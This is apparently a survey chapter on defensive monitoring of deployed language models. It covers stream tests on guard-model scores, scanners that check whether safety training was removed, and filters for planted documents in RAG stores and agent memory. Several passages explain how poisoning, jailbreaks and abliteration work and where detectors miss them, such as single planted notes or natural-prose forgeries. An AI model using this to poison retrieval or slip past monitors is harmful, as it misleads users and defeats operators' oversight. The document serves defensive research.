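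*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented in 2026, applies the idea to jailbreaks. It is motivated by evidence that attackers who keep rewording a prompt can get past even the strongest defences that check prompts one at a time. The proposed test compares a model's activations on a batch of incoming prompts with its activations on an attack-free reference set. It is adaptive, meaning it uses the data to find the features on which the two sets differ instead of fixing them in advance. It outputs these features, which help locate the attack within the batch, and an anomaly score for the whole batch.

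On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, the adaptive test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features also divided the jailbreaks into prompts that place a request inside an elaborate set-up and prompts that make it directly. The two groups had nearly perpendicular directions in activation space, so a fixed test for one direction would barely detect the other group. Benign prompts divided the same way, though, so a surge in harmless requests with elaborate set-ups might move a batch in a similar direction. A batch alarm also doesn't identify which prompts caused it, so it is better suited to starting an investigation than to blocking users.

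### Watching a stream

A service that runs indefinitely has to be tested repeatedly, and the false alarms add up. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on each day's inputs, gives a false alarm every 20 days on average and has a 99.4% chance of giving at least one in 100 days. False alarms also add up when an operator retests a single sample as it grows. Running an ordinary 5% test five times at even intervals gives a 14% chance of a false alarm, and testing forever will eventually produce one.

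For a permanent monitor, the useful measure is the average run length to a false alarm, which is the average number of inputs before the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of inputs between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold increases both.

The classic method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small excesses:

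Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the latest score in standard deviations from the old mean, and k is an allowance subtracted each time so that the sum falls back towards zero when scores are ordinary. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the scores 0.2, 1.5, 1.8, 0.9 and 2.1 give sums of 0, 1.0, 2.3, 2.7 and 4.3. The fifth input triggers the alarm, although none of the five scores crosses a 1% threshold.

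The best allowance is about half the shift that the operator wants to catch. For independent bell-curve scores, k = 0.5 and h = 5 give a false alarm about once every 930 inputs and detect a shift of one standard deviation after about 10. These figures assume that the operator knows the old mean and spread. If the operator has underestimated the mean, every score looks slightly high and false alarms come sooner.

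### Testing by betting

Testing by betting treats evidence of a change as money won in a game. A program starts with $1 and bets that the next input will look different from the reference data. It chooses a function f that should be larger after a change, and its return on the next input is

rₜ = f(Xₜ) − (average of f on the reference data)

Its wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λrₜ, where λ is the size of the bet, kept small enough that the program can never go bankrupt. If nothing has changed, the expected return is zero, so no strategy makes money on average. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most 5%, no matter how long the game lasts or how often someone checks the balance. After a real change, the wealth compounds. With λ = 0.5 and a steady return of 0.3, it grows by 15% per input and passes $20 after 22 inputs.

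A game that began months before the change would probably have lost most of its dollar by then. The remedy is to start a new $1 game at every input and add up the wealth of all the games, which takes a single line:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ)

If nothing changes, the expected total is at most the money put in, which is $1 per input. An alarm at $1,000 therefore has an average run length of at least 1,000 inputs. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single game, because a monitor that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm.

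The program may choose a new f for every bet, as long as it chooses before seeing the input it bets on. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use this freedom to let the monitor learn the direction of a shift while it runs. At each step, the version based on embeddings does the following:

1. It finds the point in the past stream where splitting the data gives the clearest difference between the mean embeddings before and after.
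2. It trains a simple classifier to tell the earlier embeddings from the later ones.
3. It uses that classifier's output as f for the next input.

When nothing has changed, the classifier learns only noise, and bets based on that noise make no money on average. After a change, each new input improves the classifier and makes the bets more profitable.

The weak point is the reference average, which the operator has to estimate. Zhou and colleagues use a separate calibration set and require that f never depend on it. They prove that the guarantee on the run length holds in the limit as this set grows. In their simulations, a set of only 30 items controlled false alarms well, but the proof doesn't cover a set that small. Leong simulated a simpler betting test on streams of 500 inputs, with a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate. The rate was at most 0.8% when the true average was known and between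 1.0% and 4.5% when the average was estimated from 500 reference scores.

Zhou and colleagues compared learned and fixed directions on text, images and hospital notes. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The quickest monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews, then bet on the answers. It soon settled on the question of whether a review mentions ambience, and was only slightly slower than a reference monitor that was given the true shift. A fixed monitor, which scored each review against a direction built from sample texts about ambience, was surprisingly slow. An engineer can therefore guess the topic correctly and still translate it into a poor direction in embedding space.

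The hospital data came from an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, and covered the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. All the adaptive monitors detected the update much sooner than the fixed ones, and the embedding version and an ensemble were the fastest on this data. The update had changed the whole structure of the notes, which embeddings capture more quickly than a few questions can. But the questions were more useful to the hospital's staff because they showed that doctors now spent less effort restructuring drafts and deleting redundant text.

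### Monitoring the scores of safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment, from June 2026, tested whether a stream monitor detects a change in the inputs to a guard model. It covered two small guard models with 86 million parameters each and two large ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare a sliding window of the guard model's latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the stream. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, known jailbreaks, or prompts ending in machine-optimised strings of characters. The experiment tested each of the four models with five kinds of shift and two window sizes, and repeated each combination 20 times, for a total of 800 runs.

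The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs, and Leong counted 694 of them (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the shift, or the monitor also raised one on a parallel stream with no shift. With the smaller window, detection took about 40 inputs on average. False-alarm rates ranged from 2% for one small classifier to 9.5% for the other, DeBERTa. Detecting paraphrased requests took 28 inputs with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, but detecting optimised strings took longer with DeBERTa than with either large model. An operator should therefore calibrate the monitor separately for each classifier.

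These shifts are easy to detect because the traffic switched completely from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The monitor detected a change in the scores, which might mean that the guard model was working perfectly on a wave of attacks. To test weaker contamination, Leong simulated traffic with a small, steady share of shifted inputs. The sliding window needed 20% contamination to detect 80% of the shifts, while CUSUM needed only 4% and took about 930 inputs. At 12%, CUSUM took 88 inputs, while the window took more than 1,400 and found only 55% of the shifts. These results are somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because the simulation drew the shifted scores from an idealised curve and started each detector exactly when the shift began.

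When Leong gave the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor and a simple betting test the same reference scores in this setting, the monitor took 28 inputs on average to detect the change and the betting test took 36. Betting's main advantage is its control over false alarms, unless the program also learns what to bet on, as in Zhou and colleagues' method. In a smaller test, MMD on the classifiers' internal vectors detected the change in all 120 streams at the first full window, with false-positive rates from 0% to 10%.

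### Has the model changed, or the inputs?

An alarm shows that the numbers have changed but doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists prompts, users, retrieved documents, tools, and model updates as possible causes. Further analysis of the live data rarely separates these causes, because several can change in the same week.

An operator can isolate a change in the model by rerunning fixed prompts or re-embedding fixed texts, and a change in the inputs by running old and new inputs through one archived copy of the model. Suppose the mean anomaly score rose from 10 in May to 15 in June. If June's model gives 14 on May's prompts, and May's model gives 11 on June's prompts, most of the rise comes from the model. In a RAG system, the operator also has to freeze a copy of the document store, or the retrieved passages will differ between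 runs. A company that rents a hosted model can rerun fixed prompts but may lose access to the old version, so it should save that version's outputs while it can.

Google's activation-based model scanner (AMS) uses fixed prompts to check whether an open-weight model still has its safety training. Anyone can download such a model, remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests and publish the result, perhaps under the original name. *Introducing AMS* (2026) argues that testing a model by sending it harmful requests is slow and never covers everything. Someone can also train a model to refuse the well-known test prompts but comply with other harmful requests.

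Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes how the scanner works. It has 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, prompt injection and refusal. In one pair, the first prompt asks how to build an explosive device at home and the second asks how to build a birdhouse. The scanner records the activations at the last token of each prompt, in a layer between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. It draws a direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and computes

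separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts along that direction, and σ is their typical spread. Safety training tends to push the two groups apart. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had a separation of 5.67 for harmful content, while the base model without safety training had 0.69.

The scanner's first check needs no reference and passes any model whose separation is above 3.5. Its second check compares the model with a stored scan of the original. The model passes if the directions from the two scans have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the separation has changed by less than 20%. Scanning an unmodified model again gave the same numbers, and compressing Llama's weights to 4 bits changed the separation by at most 4.4%, so a model can pass the second check after some harmless changes. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

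Messenger tested the scanner on 14 model configurations, classifying each one with thresholds computed from the other 13. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly, or 71%. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 42% to 92%. Two of the four errors are arguably faults in the labels. For example, a Mistral model labelled as safety-trained scored only 1.39, which is consistent with its complying with 95% of harmful test requests.

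The other two errors are more serious. A version of Gemma 2 9B edited to stop refusing scored 4.54 and complied with every harmful request. DarkIdol, a retrained Llama, scored 5.45 and complied with 97% of them. Both models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently but no longer acted on the difference. Messenger concludes that the second check catches the Gemma model but that neither check catches DarkIdol. The Gemma result is doubtful, though, because at the layer where the original model's separation was strongest, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the limits. The similarity fell below 0.8 only at other layers.

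A larger comparison was less favourable. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tried the scanner on 57 models that had lost their refusals and 37 with harmless modifications, using thresholds set on other model families. The first check detected 35% of the altered models. The second detected 42%, with a 20% false-positive rate. Hurtado's own method, which measures how much of the original model's harmful–harmless gap remains and examines how the weights have changed, detected 90% with an 11% false-positive rate. Rerunning fixed prompts can reliably show that a model's activations have changed, but deciding whether the model has become less safe depends heavily on what the engineer measures.

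Hurtado's method also failed when Hurtado used an already altered model as the "original" reference. It passed both of the altered models in the test.

### Harmless changes and recalibration

Most changes in the inputs to a busy service are harmless. Leong tested a monitor on a stream of harmless prompts from several sources, including coding questions, creative writing and long conversations. The monitor had been calibrated on more uniform prompts, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Recalibrating the monitor on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. It is unclear how CUSUM behaves on such traffic. Its false-alarm rate was close to 100% in one run and 6.6% in another of nominally the same experiment, and Leong could not reconcile the two.

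More data makes alarms about harmless shifts more common. With a million inputs a day, the test from the start of this section would usually detect a shift of 0.003 standard deviations, and the mix of topics in real traffic moves by more than that from one day to the next. *Test for Non-Negligible Adverse Shifts* therefore tests whether the new sample is substantially worse than the old one, not just different, by comparing how many outliers each contains.

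A more direct approach is to monitor the error rate. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) raise an alarm only when a model's average error rate exceeds its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. Because human labels are expensive, they combine a few of them with many automatic ones. Suppose an automatic grader finds errors in 9% of a large sample. People also check a small subset and find errors in 7% of it, where the grader found 10%. The grader overcounts by three points, so the corrected estimate is 6%. The method gives such estimates a margin of uncertainty that stays valid however long monitoring continues, without assuming anything about the grader's quality.

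This test averages the error rate from the first day of deployment, so it can be slow to react. After 100 weeks with a 5% error rate, a jump to 25% takes another 18 weeks to lift the average above 8%. The operator can restart the average periodically, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm. Rare attacks are harder for this test to detect. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and every attack succeeds, the overall error rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points. A test for any change, harmful or not, might catch such attacks if they are unusual enough, so a cautious operator would use both tests and treat an alarm from the second as a reason to investigate.

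If the change that caused an alarm turns out to be harmless, the operator has to recalibrate the monitor on recent data, or it will keep raising the alarm. But the recent data may already contain the problem the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose 2% of last month's inputs were attacks and that they had the highest anomaly scores. If the operator resets the threshold to the 99th percentile of last month's scores, half of those attacks would now pass. The alarms stop, so the recalibration appears to have worked. An attacker who knows the recalibration schedule could cause this deliberately.

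A reference set that is updated every week can also miss slow drift. A drift of 0.05 standard deviations a week may be too small to detect against the previous week, but it adds up to 2.6 standard deviations in a year. Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments because a fixed one becomes outdated. Keeping the original reference as well, and comparing against it every few months, would expose the slow drift.

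Before adopting a new reference set, someone should read a sample of the inputs that caused the alarm, especially those that a classifier most easily distinguishes from the old data. The operator can also run a stored collection of known attacks through the recalibrated monitor. If the monitor detects far fewer of them than before, the new reference set probably contains similar inputs. If the alarm was caused by replacing the embedding model, the operator can re-embed the old reference texts and refit the detector on them instead of using recent data. This requires having kept the texts, not just their vectors.

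## How can planted documents be found in a vector database?

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) says that a planted document must first be retrieved by the search and then make the language model give the answer the attacker wants. A filter that reads text can look for wording that would mislead the model. The search returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's, so making a planted document retrievable can also leave traces in its embedding.

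The trace a planted document leaves depends on how many questions the attacker wants to influence. A document meant to reach every user has to come up for a huge range of queries, so it collects an abnormal number of hits. A document meant to change the answer to one question, such as a question about a company's refund policy, only needs an embedding close to that question's. Attackers often plant several documents that support the same false answer, and the embeddings of these documents tend to cluster. A document aimed at sensitive questions may also stand out because it gets many hits from those questions and hardly any from others.

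### Hubs, natural and planted

A hub is an entry that the search returns for very many unrelated queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on an image search system in which one planted item came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. By comparison, if a store has 5,000 entries and each search returns 20, the average entry appears in 0.4% of result lists.

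Some hubs arise without any attacker. Suppose queries and entries each consist of 768 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between a query q and an entry x is

‖q − x‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 q·x

The term ‖x‖² is the entry's squared distance from the centre, and it doesn't depend on the query. It is small for an entry near the centre, which reduces that entry's squared distance to every query. The reduction is 78 or more for roughly 2% of entries, while the squared distances from a typical query to the entries have a standard deviation of about 68.

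An entry near the center of the data is slightly closer to the average query than other entries are. This matters little in two dimensions, because a query near the edge has other entries right beside it. In 768 dimensions, about 95% of entries lie between 37.5 and 41 units from the query, so being slightly closer often decides which ones come first. Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes the differences in length, but real embeddings also tend to share a common direction, and entries close to that direction are fairly similar to everything. In a company's document store, a general "About us" page might be a natural hub, appearing in the results for many unrelated queries. A high hit count is therefore a reason to read an entry, but it doesn't prove that someone planted it.

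### Counting hits

Habler and colleagues built an open-source scanner at Cisco that looks for hubs as follows:

1. It assembles test queries. In the experiments there were 10,000, half of them embeddings of random entries and half the centres of clusters in the store. An operator who has real user queries can add them.
2. It fetches the 20 nearest entries for each query and credits each one with a hit. Hits at a higher rank or a smaller distance count for more.
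3. It converts each entry's weighted count into a robust z-score.
4. It measures how evenly an entry's hits are spread over different groups of queries.
5. For the 200 most suspicious entries, it adds random noise to the queries and counts again.
6. It adds up the results, with a weight of 1 for the z-score, 0.3 for spread and 0.2 for stability under noise. Two further checks, for single topics and for stores that mix text with images, have a weight of 0.5 each.

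An ordinary z-score works badly here because a large hub inflates the mean and standard deviation used to judge it. Suppose seven entries have weighted counts of 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 90. The mean is 17 and the standard deviation is 29.8, so the last entry scores (90 − 17)/29.8 = 2.4, which looks unremarkable. With seven entries, no score can exceed 2.45, even if the last count were 9,000.

A robust z-score replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

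z = (count − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the result match an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. In the example, the median is 5. The distances from it are 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 85, and their median is 1. The last entry now scores 85/1.4826 = 57.

The formula fails in a large store if the scanner runs too few queries. Ten thousand queries that return 20 results each produce 200,000 hits, so in a store of a million entries, at least 80% of the entries get none. The median and the MAD are then both zero, and the formula divides by zero. An engineer would have to run more queries or score only the entries that have hits.

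The spread score is the entropy of an entry's hits over C groups of similar queries, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

spread = −Σ p_c log p_c / log C

Here p_c is the share of the entry's hits that come from group c. With four groups, an entry with 10 hits from each scores 1, and an entry with 37 hits from one group and one from each of the others scores 0.25. Hubs planted to catch all queries had a spread of 0.92, and hubs aimed at one topic had a spread of 0.06. The spread means little without the hit count, since an obscure entry with only one hit from each group also scores 1.

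The stability score is an entry's number of hits after noise is added to the queries, divided by its original number. An ordinary entry should lose hits under noise, while a hub should keep them. In one test, hits for the main kind of planted hub changed by less than 4%, and hits for a cruder kind changed by up to 68%. Habler and colleagues present this as a way to catch the cruder kind, but the scanner adds points for stability, so a defender would have to look for unusually unstable entries separately. The test also used noise of 0.15 per number instead of the default 0.01, which makes the noise more than three times as long as a 512-number query of length 1.

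### What the scanner found

Habler and colleagues measured recall (the detection rate) at fixed alert budgets. An alert budget is the share of the store that someone reviews, starting with the highest-scoring items. In each of two image collections of about 5,000 items, they planted ten hubs. At a budget of 0.2%, the reviewer would check ten items, nine of which were planted, so recall was 90%. At 0.4%, the top 20 items included all ten hubs and ten harmless items, so recall was 100% and half the alerts were false. In a collection of financial texts, the five planted hubs had the five highest scores.

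The hit count contributed most to detection. On one of the image collections, it alone found eight of the ten hubs at the 0.2% budget, and adding the spread score raised this to ten. The full scanner found nine on the same data, so differences of one hub probably mean little.

These budgets may be impractical in a large store, where 0.2% of a million entries is 2,000 documents to read to find ten hubs. A fixed threshold might work better. When Habler and colleagues scanned a million web passages with nothing planted in them, 99.9% scored below about 5, and none of the passages within the alert budget reached 10. The planted hubs in the small collections had scored 13 to 17. This gap is encouraging, but the large scan tested only for false alarms, not whether planted hubs would be detected at that size.

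The method also assumes that planted entries are rare. With the hit count alone, AUROC on five collections was 1.00 as long as planted entries made up no more than 2% of the store. At 30%, it fell to 0.62 for computer code and 0.69 for medical abstracts. An operator should be able to notice by other means that nearly a third of the store is new.

### Why scans also have to run topic by topic

A hub aimed at one topic can be hard to see in a scan of the whole store. Suppose 1% of test queries concern pensions and a planted entry comes up for all of them. Its retrieval rate is 100% among pension queries but 1% overall. The overall rate is only two and a half times the average of 0.4%, and many natural hubs have higher rates.

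Habler and colleagues tested this with ten planted topic hubs and 15 harmless hubs that attracted queries of all kinds. The harmless hubs filled the alert budget, so the scan of the whole store found none of the planted ones. The AUROC was still 0.995 because the planted hubs ranked above nearly everything else, but they ranked too low to fall within the budget. When the scanner used only queries from the targeted topic, it found all ten.

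A defender doesn't know the targeted topic in advance, so they have to scan every topic, using labels from the documents' metadata or from clustering. One of the image collections has 101 topics, and reviewing the top ten entries in each could mean 1,010 alerts in a store of 5,010 items. Narrower topics also leave fewer queries for each count, and a document planted for a single question isn't a hub in any topic. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with few hits may escape the scanner.

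### Documents that bunch together

If an attack targets a single question, a defender can wait until someone asks it and examine the documents the search returns. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *BiRD* that planted documents would stand out because they all have to lie close to the same query, whereas genuine documents have different origins and subjects and remain scattered.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the bunching of planted documents in 900 cases, testing three attacks on 100 questions from each of three question sets. In 896 cases, the planted documents were closer to one another on average than to the genuine ones. In 862, a clustering algorithm put all the retrieved planted documents into one group. The average distance between planted documents ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 depending on the attack and question set, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 between genuine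 ones.

GuardRAG uses this to filter the results before the language model reads them:

1. It fetches ten documents instead of the usual five, and drops near-copies, meaning those with a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more to a higher-ranked document.
2. It finds each document's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and looks for the largest gap. The middle of the gap becomes the distance below which documents join a group. If that value is above 0.702, a cap set from clean data, no groups form.
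3. Among groups of at least three documents, it removes the one with the highest score. The score rises with the group's similarity to the query, its size and its tightness.

One of the questions was what a football statistics body had voted Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Five planted passages contained the false answer "World's Best Defender". Their nearest-neighbour distances were between 0.32 and 0.36, while the other five passages' distances were at least 0.61. The cut-off was 0.49, and the planted passages formed one group, which GuardRAG removed. The model then correctly answered "World's Best Goalkeeper".

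Another question was which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Five planted passages and four correct ones were all so similar that the largest gap came after the ninth document. GuardRAG removed all nine and left the model with a page about apartments for rent. The model still gave the right county, but without any evidence for it.

With three planted documents per question, GuardRAG reduced one model's rate of attacker-chosen answers from 76% to 3% and raised its accuracy from 22% to 86%. Its main weakness is that it can mistake genuine documents that agree with each other for planted ones. GuardRAG has no separate test of whether an attack is happening, so it removes the most suspicious group of three or more documents even from a clean store. On clean data, accuracy was 90%, but when Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of the correct passages, it fell to 72% and the filter discarded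 36% of the genuine documents. A newspaper archive would often contain similar groups of genuine documents, such as ten articles reporting the same event.

BiRD compares rankings instead of distances. It retrieves 20 documents for the query, then uses each document as a query and retrieves a ranking for it too. It computes Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the two orders, using the documents that appear in both. For five shared documents in the same order except that the top two have swapped places, ρ is 0.9. The document's score is

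S = similarity to the query / (1 − ρ)

and BiRD drops the document if S exceeds 2.5. A document with a similarity of 0.8 goes if ρ is above 0.68. Planted documents tend to have a high ρ because they sit next to the query and next to one another, so the same companions top both lists.

Gao and colleagues tested 27 combinations of language model, search model and question set, with five planted documents per question. The attacker's answer appeared in 75% to 95% of responses without a defence and in 6% to 51% with the BiRD filter. BiRD also removed useful documents, and accuracy on clean data fell by an average of 11 percentage points across the combinations and by 22 in the worst one. It made practically no difference against a second attack, which used prompt injection and whose average success rate rose by one percentage point.

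### What remains when only one document is planted?

GuardRAG is designed never to remove a group of fewer than three documents, so it keeps a planted document that is alone or in a pair. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak when the search returns only a few planted documents. BiRD can still score a single document, but without other planted documents at the top of both rankings, it has to rely on closeness to the query, and a good answer is also close to the query.

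A single planted document is less likely to mislead the model than several are, since the model may also read genuine passages that contradict it. But Habler and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Zenity Labs that one document reliably misled Microsoft 365 Copilot. If that document targets one question, a defender can't count on it being retrieved unusually often or on finding a tight cluster of planted documents. The remaining evidence is its wording, its retrieval record and its origin, including any check made before it was stored.

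### Why position alone misleads

Distance from the query can't separate planted documents from relevant ones, because both lie close to it. Kim and colleagues conclude that a classifier using only embeddings risks missing planted documents and discarding the ones that answer the question. They also tested a simple filter on vector length. It worked well with one search model, Contriever, but with another, DPR, it removed at most 2% of the documents planted by a standard attack. A statistical sign of planted documents can therefore disappear when the operator changes the embedding model.

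GMTP uses the embedding model to select up to ten words that contribute most to a document's similarity to the query. It hides these words one at a time, uses a small language model to estimate how likely each original word was, and averages the five lowest probabilities. This average tends to be low for text tuned to match a query, because its important words are often out of place. On one question set, the average was 0.02% for planted documents and 29% for relevant ones. With DPR as the embedding model, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the planted documents across three attacks and three question sets. A simpler measure of how natural the whole text is caught only 21% to 62% of documents from an attack designed to produce smooth text.

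GMTP also lowered a standard measure of search quality by between a quarter and a third on one question set, even without an attack. Kim and colleagues didn't test false documents written in natural prose, like the forged refund notice, and they expect GMTP to have trouble detecting them. The notice's author can't guarantee that the search will return it, but it has a good chance of appearing when someone asks about refunds.

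Detection also depends on what else is in the store. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, planted documents about topics such as bypassing a login in two collections: 67,941 questions and answers from a computer security forum, and 96,561 Wikipedia articles. Thornton rated each detector by its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

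Flagging documents by their distance from the centre of the collection gave an F1 score of 0.182 on Wikipedia and 0.014 on the forum. If a detector catches two thirds of the planted documents, an F1 score of 0.014 means that only about one in 140 of the documents it flags is planted. A search for rare words scored 0.400 on Wikipedia and 0.010 on the forum, where words like "bypass" and "injection" are common.

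The best signal was each document's retrieval record. Thornton calculated the share of a document's hits that came from sensitive queries rather than harmless ones, so a document with nine sensitive hits and one harmless hit scores 0.9. This detector had an F1 score of 0.632 on Wikipedia and 0.171 on the forum. The forum is still harder, probably because a genuine post about recovering a locked account also gets most of its hits from sensitive queries. The operator also has to decide which queries are sensitive, and a new document has no retrieval record until people have searched for a while.

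Thornton calls the detection results exploratory, and the samples are small. The comparison between collections used nine attacks on each, with two planted documents per attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, using the retrieval record caught 66.7% of planted documents on Wikipedia and 16.7% on the forum. If those percentages refer to all 18 planted documents in each collection, they correspond to 12 and 3 documents. Larger runs of 25 and 50 attacks measured attack success, not detection.

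In one of those larger runs, changing the search method helped more than any detector. Both planted documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks on the forum with vector search alone, but in none after Thornton combined it with keyword search. Documents tailored to both kinds of search still got through in all 25 trials, although Thornton ran these on a much smaller sample of 2,000 posts.

### A test on Swedish public documents

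The most discouraging evidence about scanning embeddings comes from *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation* (Källman and Sjödahl, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The thesis used documents for a public employees' digital assistant. Half of it is about storing tables, but tables make up only 7% of the passages, so the detection results mostly concern ordinary text.

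Källman and Sjödahl used 16,828 passages from the Swedish government and 5,537 from the national media agency. They planted prompt injections (300 and 92) and passages of hate speech (288 and 83) among them. They tested an isolation forest and HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters and flags passages that belong to none or lie at a cluster's edge. Both detectors worked on embeddings that another algorithm had compressed to fewer dimensions. For comparison, they also ran text classifiers trained to recognise injections or hate speech. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

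| Detector | Injections, government | Injections, media agency | Hate speech, government | Hate speech, media agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 39%, 37% | 62%, 58% | 50%, 25% | 24%, 37% |
| Isolation forest | 23%, 21% | 9%, 9% | 10%, 11% | 4%, 5% |
| Text classifier | 64%, 1% | 79%, 10% | 57%, 1% | 65%, 10% |

In most cases, the embedding detectors flagged planted and genuine passages at nearly the same rate, as random selection would. HDBSCAN did better than chance on hate speech in the government documents but worse than chance on hate speech in the media agency's documents. These results somewhat overstate how well the detectors would find unknown planted passages, because Källman and Sjödahl tuned both detectors using the known ones.

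A likely reason is that the detectors looked for isolated passages, while hundreds of similar injections can form a dense cluster. GuardRAG treats a tight group as suspicious, which makes sense for ten documents returned for one question, since they should vary somewhat. HDBSCAN treats a tight group as normal, which makes sense for a whole store, since it naturally contains groups of similar forms and reports. The planted passages also weren't tuned to match particular queries, so this experiment doesn't test the retrieval traces that the Cisco scanner and BiRD look for.

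The embedding detectors were much faster than the classifiers. On the government documents, the isolation forest took about 50 seconds and the classifiers about 35 minutes. Källman and Sjödahl therefore also tried running the classifier only on passages that a detector had flagged. With HDBSCAN on hate speech in the government documents, this took four and a half minutes, and three quarters of the passages flagged in the end were planted, compared with just under half for the classifier alone. But the share of planted passages detected fell from 57% to 35%, because HDBSCAN missed some that the classifier would have caught. They recommend this combination for its speed. For a database that changes slowly, though, it seems worth spending 35 minutes of computing to find many more of the planted passages.

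Each of the two classifiers covers only one kind of attack. Neither could process Swedish, so Källman and Sjödahl had to translate every passage into English first. Their timings don't include the translation.

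## How can an entry be checked before it is stored, and shown later to be unaltered?

The scans and filters described so far look for planted documents already in a store. An operator can also test each entry before storing it. Such tests matter most for agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks over several steps. Many agents keep notes between conversations by embedding whatever seems worth remembering and adding it to a vector database. When a related question comes up, the agent retrieves the closest notes and relies on them.

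### Why memory needs a check at writing time

A false statement stops affecting an agent without lasting memory when the conversation ends, but an agent with memory retrieves it in every later session that matches it. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted three false notes for each of 120 questions in an established memory test. The notes were ordinary sentences, such as a claim that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the user had 20. They made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%.

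The agent already screened the text of every note before storing it. In a separate test, this screen caught 83% of indirect prompt injections, but it caught none of the 360 false notes. The text of a false note about playlists, for example, doesn't show that its number is wrong.

The chance that an agent retrieves a planted note at least once also grows with use. If a share p of questions retrieves one, the chance over n questions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) applies the formula to an attack with p = 0.14 and an agent that answers five questions per session. The chance is 53% after one session and 95% after four. The formula treats questions as independent, so it overstates the risk for a user who rarely raises the targeted subject.

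Removing planted notes after they are stored gets harder as they accumulate. The method in *MemAudit* (2026) stopped an attack completely when planted notes made up 10% or 15% of the memory. It failed at 24%, because the notes then supported one another and no longer stood out.

A check at writing time also examines each entry only once, whereas a check at reading time can wrongly withhold the same entry repeatedly. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran both checks on harmless conversations, using a language model as the judge. The judge blocked 9 of 2,250 turns at writing time and dropped 2.2% of the retrieved notes at reading time, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one note. A blind audit of 50 dropped notes found a good reason for dropping only two. Neither check detectably lowered the agent's accuracy. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the writing-time check, but Bhowmik doesn't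 count this as a benefit because blocking a turn also changes which notes the agent extracts afterwards. Timing may not explain the whole difference between the checks, because at reading time the judge's prompt included a warning about planted notes and showed each note without the original conversation.

### Comparing a new entry with recent queries

Like a planted document, a planted note has to lie close to the questions it targets. Gowda's detector, MEMSAD, uses that closeness as its anomaly score:

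s(c) = ½ × (highest similarity of c to any recent query) + ½ × (average similarity of c to all recent queries)

Here c is the new entry, and similarity means cosine similarity between embeddings. The maximum rises when an entry targets one question, and the average rises when it targets many. To set the threshold, the operator scores a reference set of harmless entries against the same queries and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the results. MEMSAD rejects a new entry if

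s(c) > μ + κσ

where κ is a multiple that the operator chooses.

Suppose μ is 0.40, σ is 0.08 and κ is 2, which puts the threshold at 0.56. A new entry has similarities of 0.84, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.31 to four recent queries. The maximum is 0.84 and the average is 0.45, so the score is 0.645 and MEMSAD rejects the entry. Another entry, with similarities of 0.52, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, has a score of 0.45, so the agent stores it. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, this rule rejects about 2.3% of harmless entries. With a history of 20 queries, each check takes less than a millisecond.

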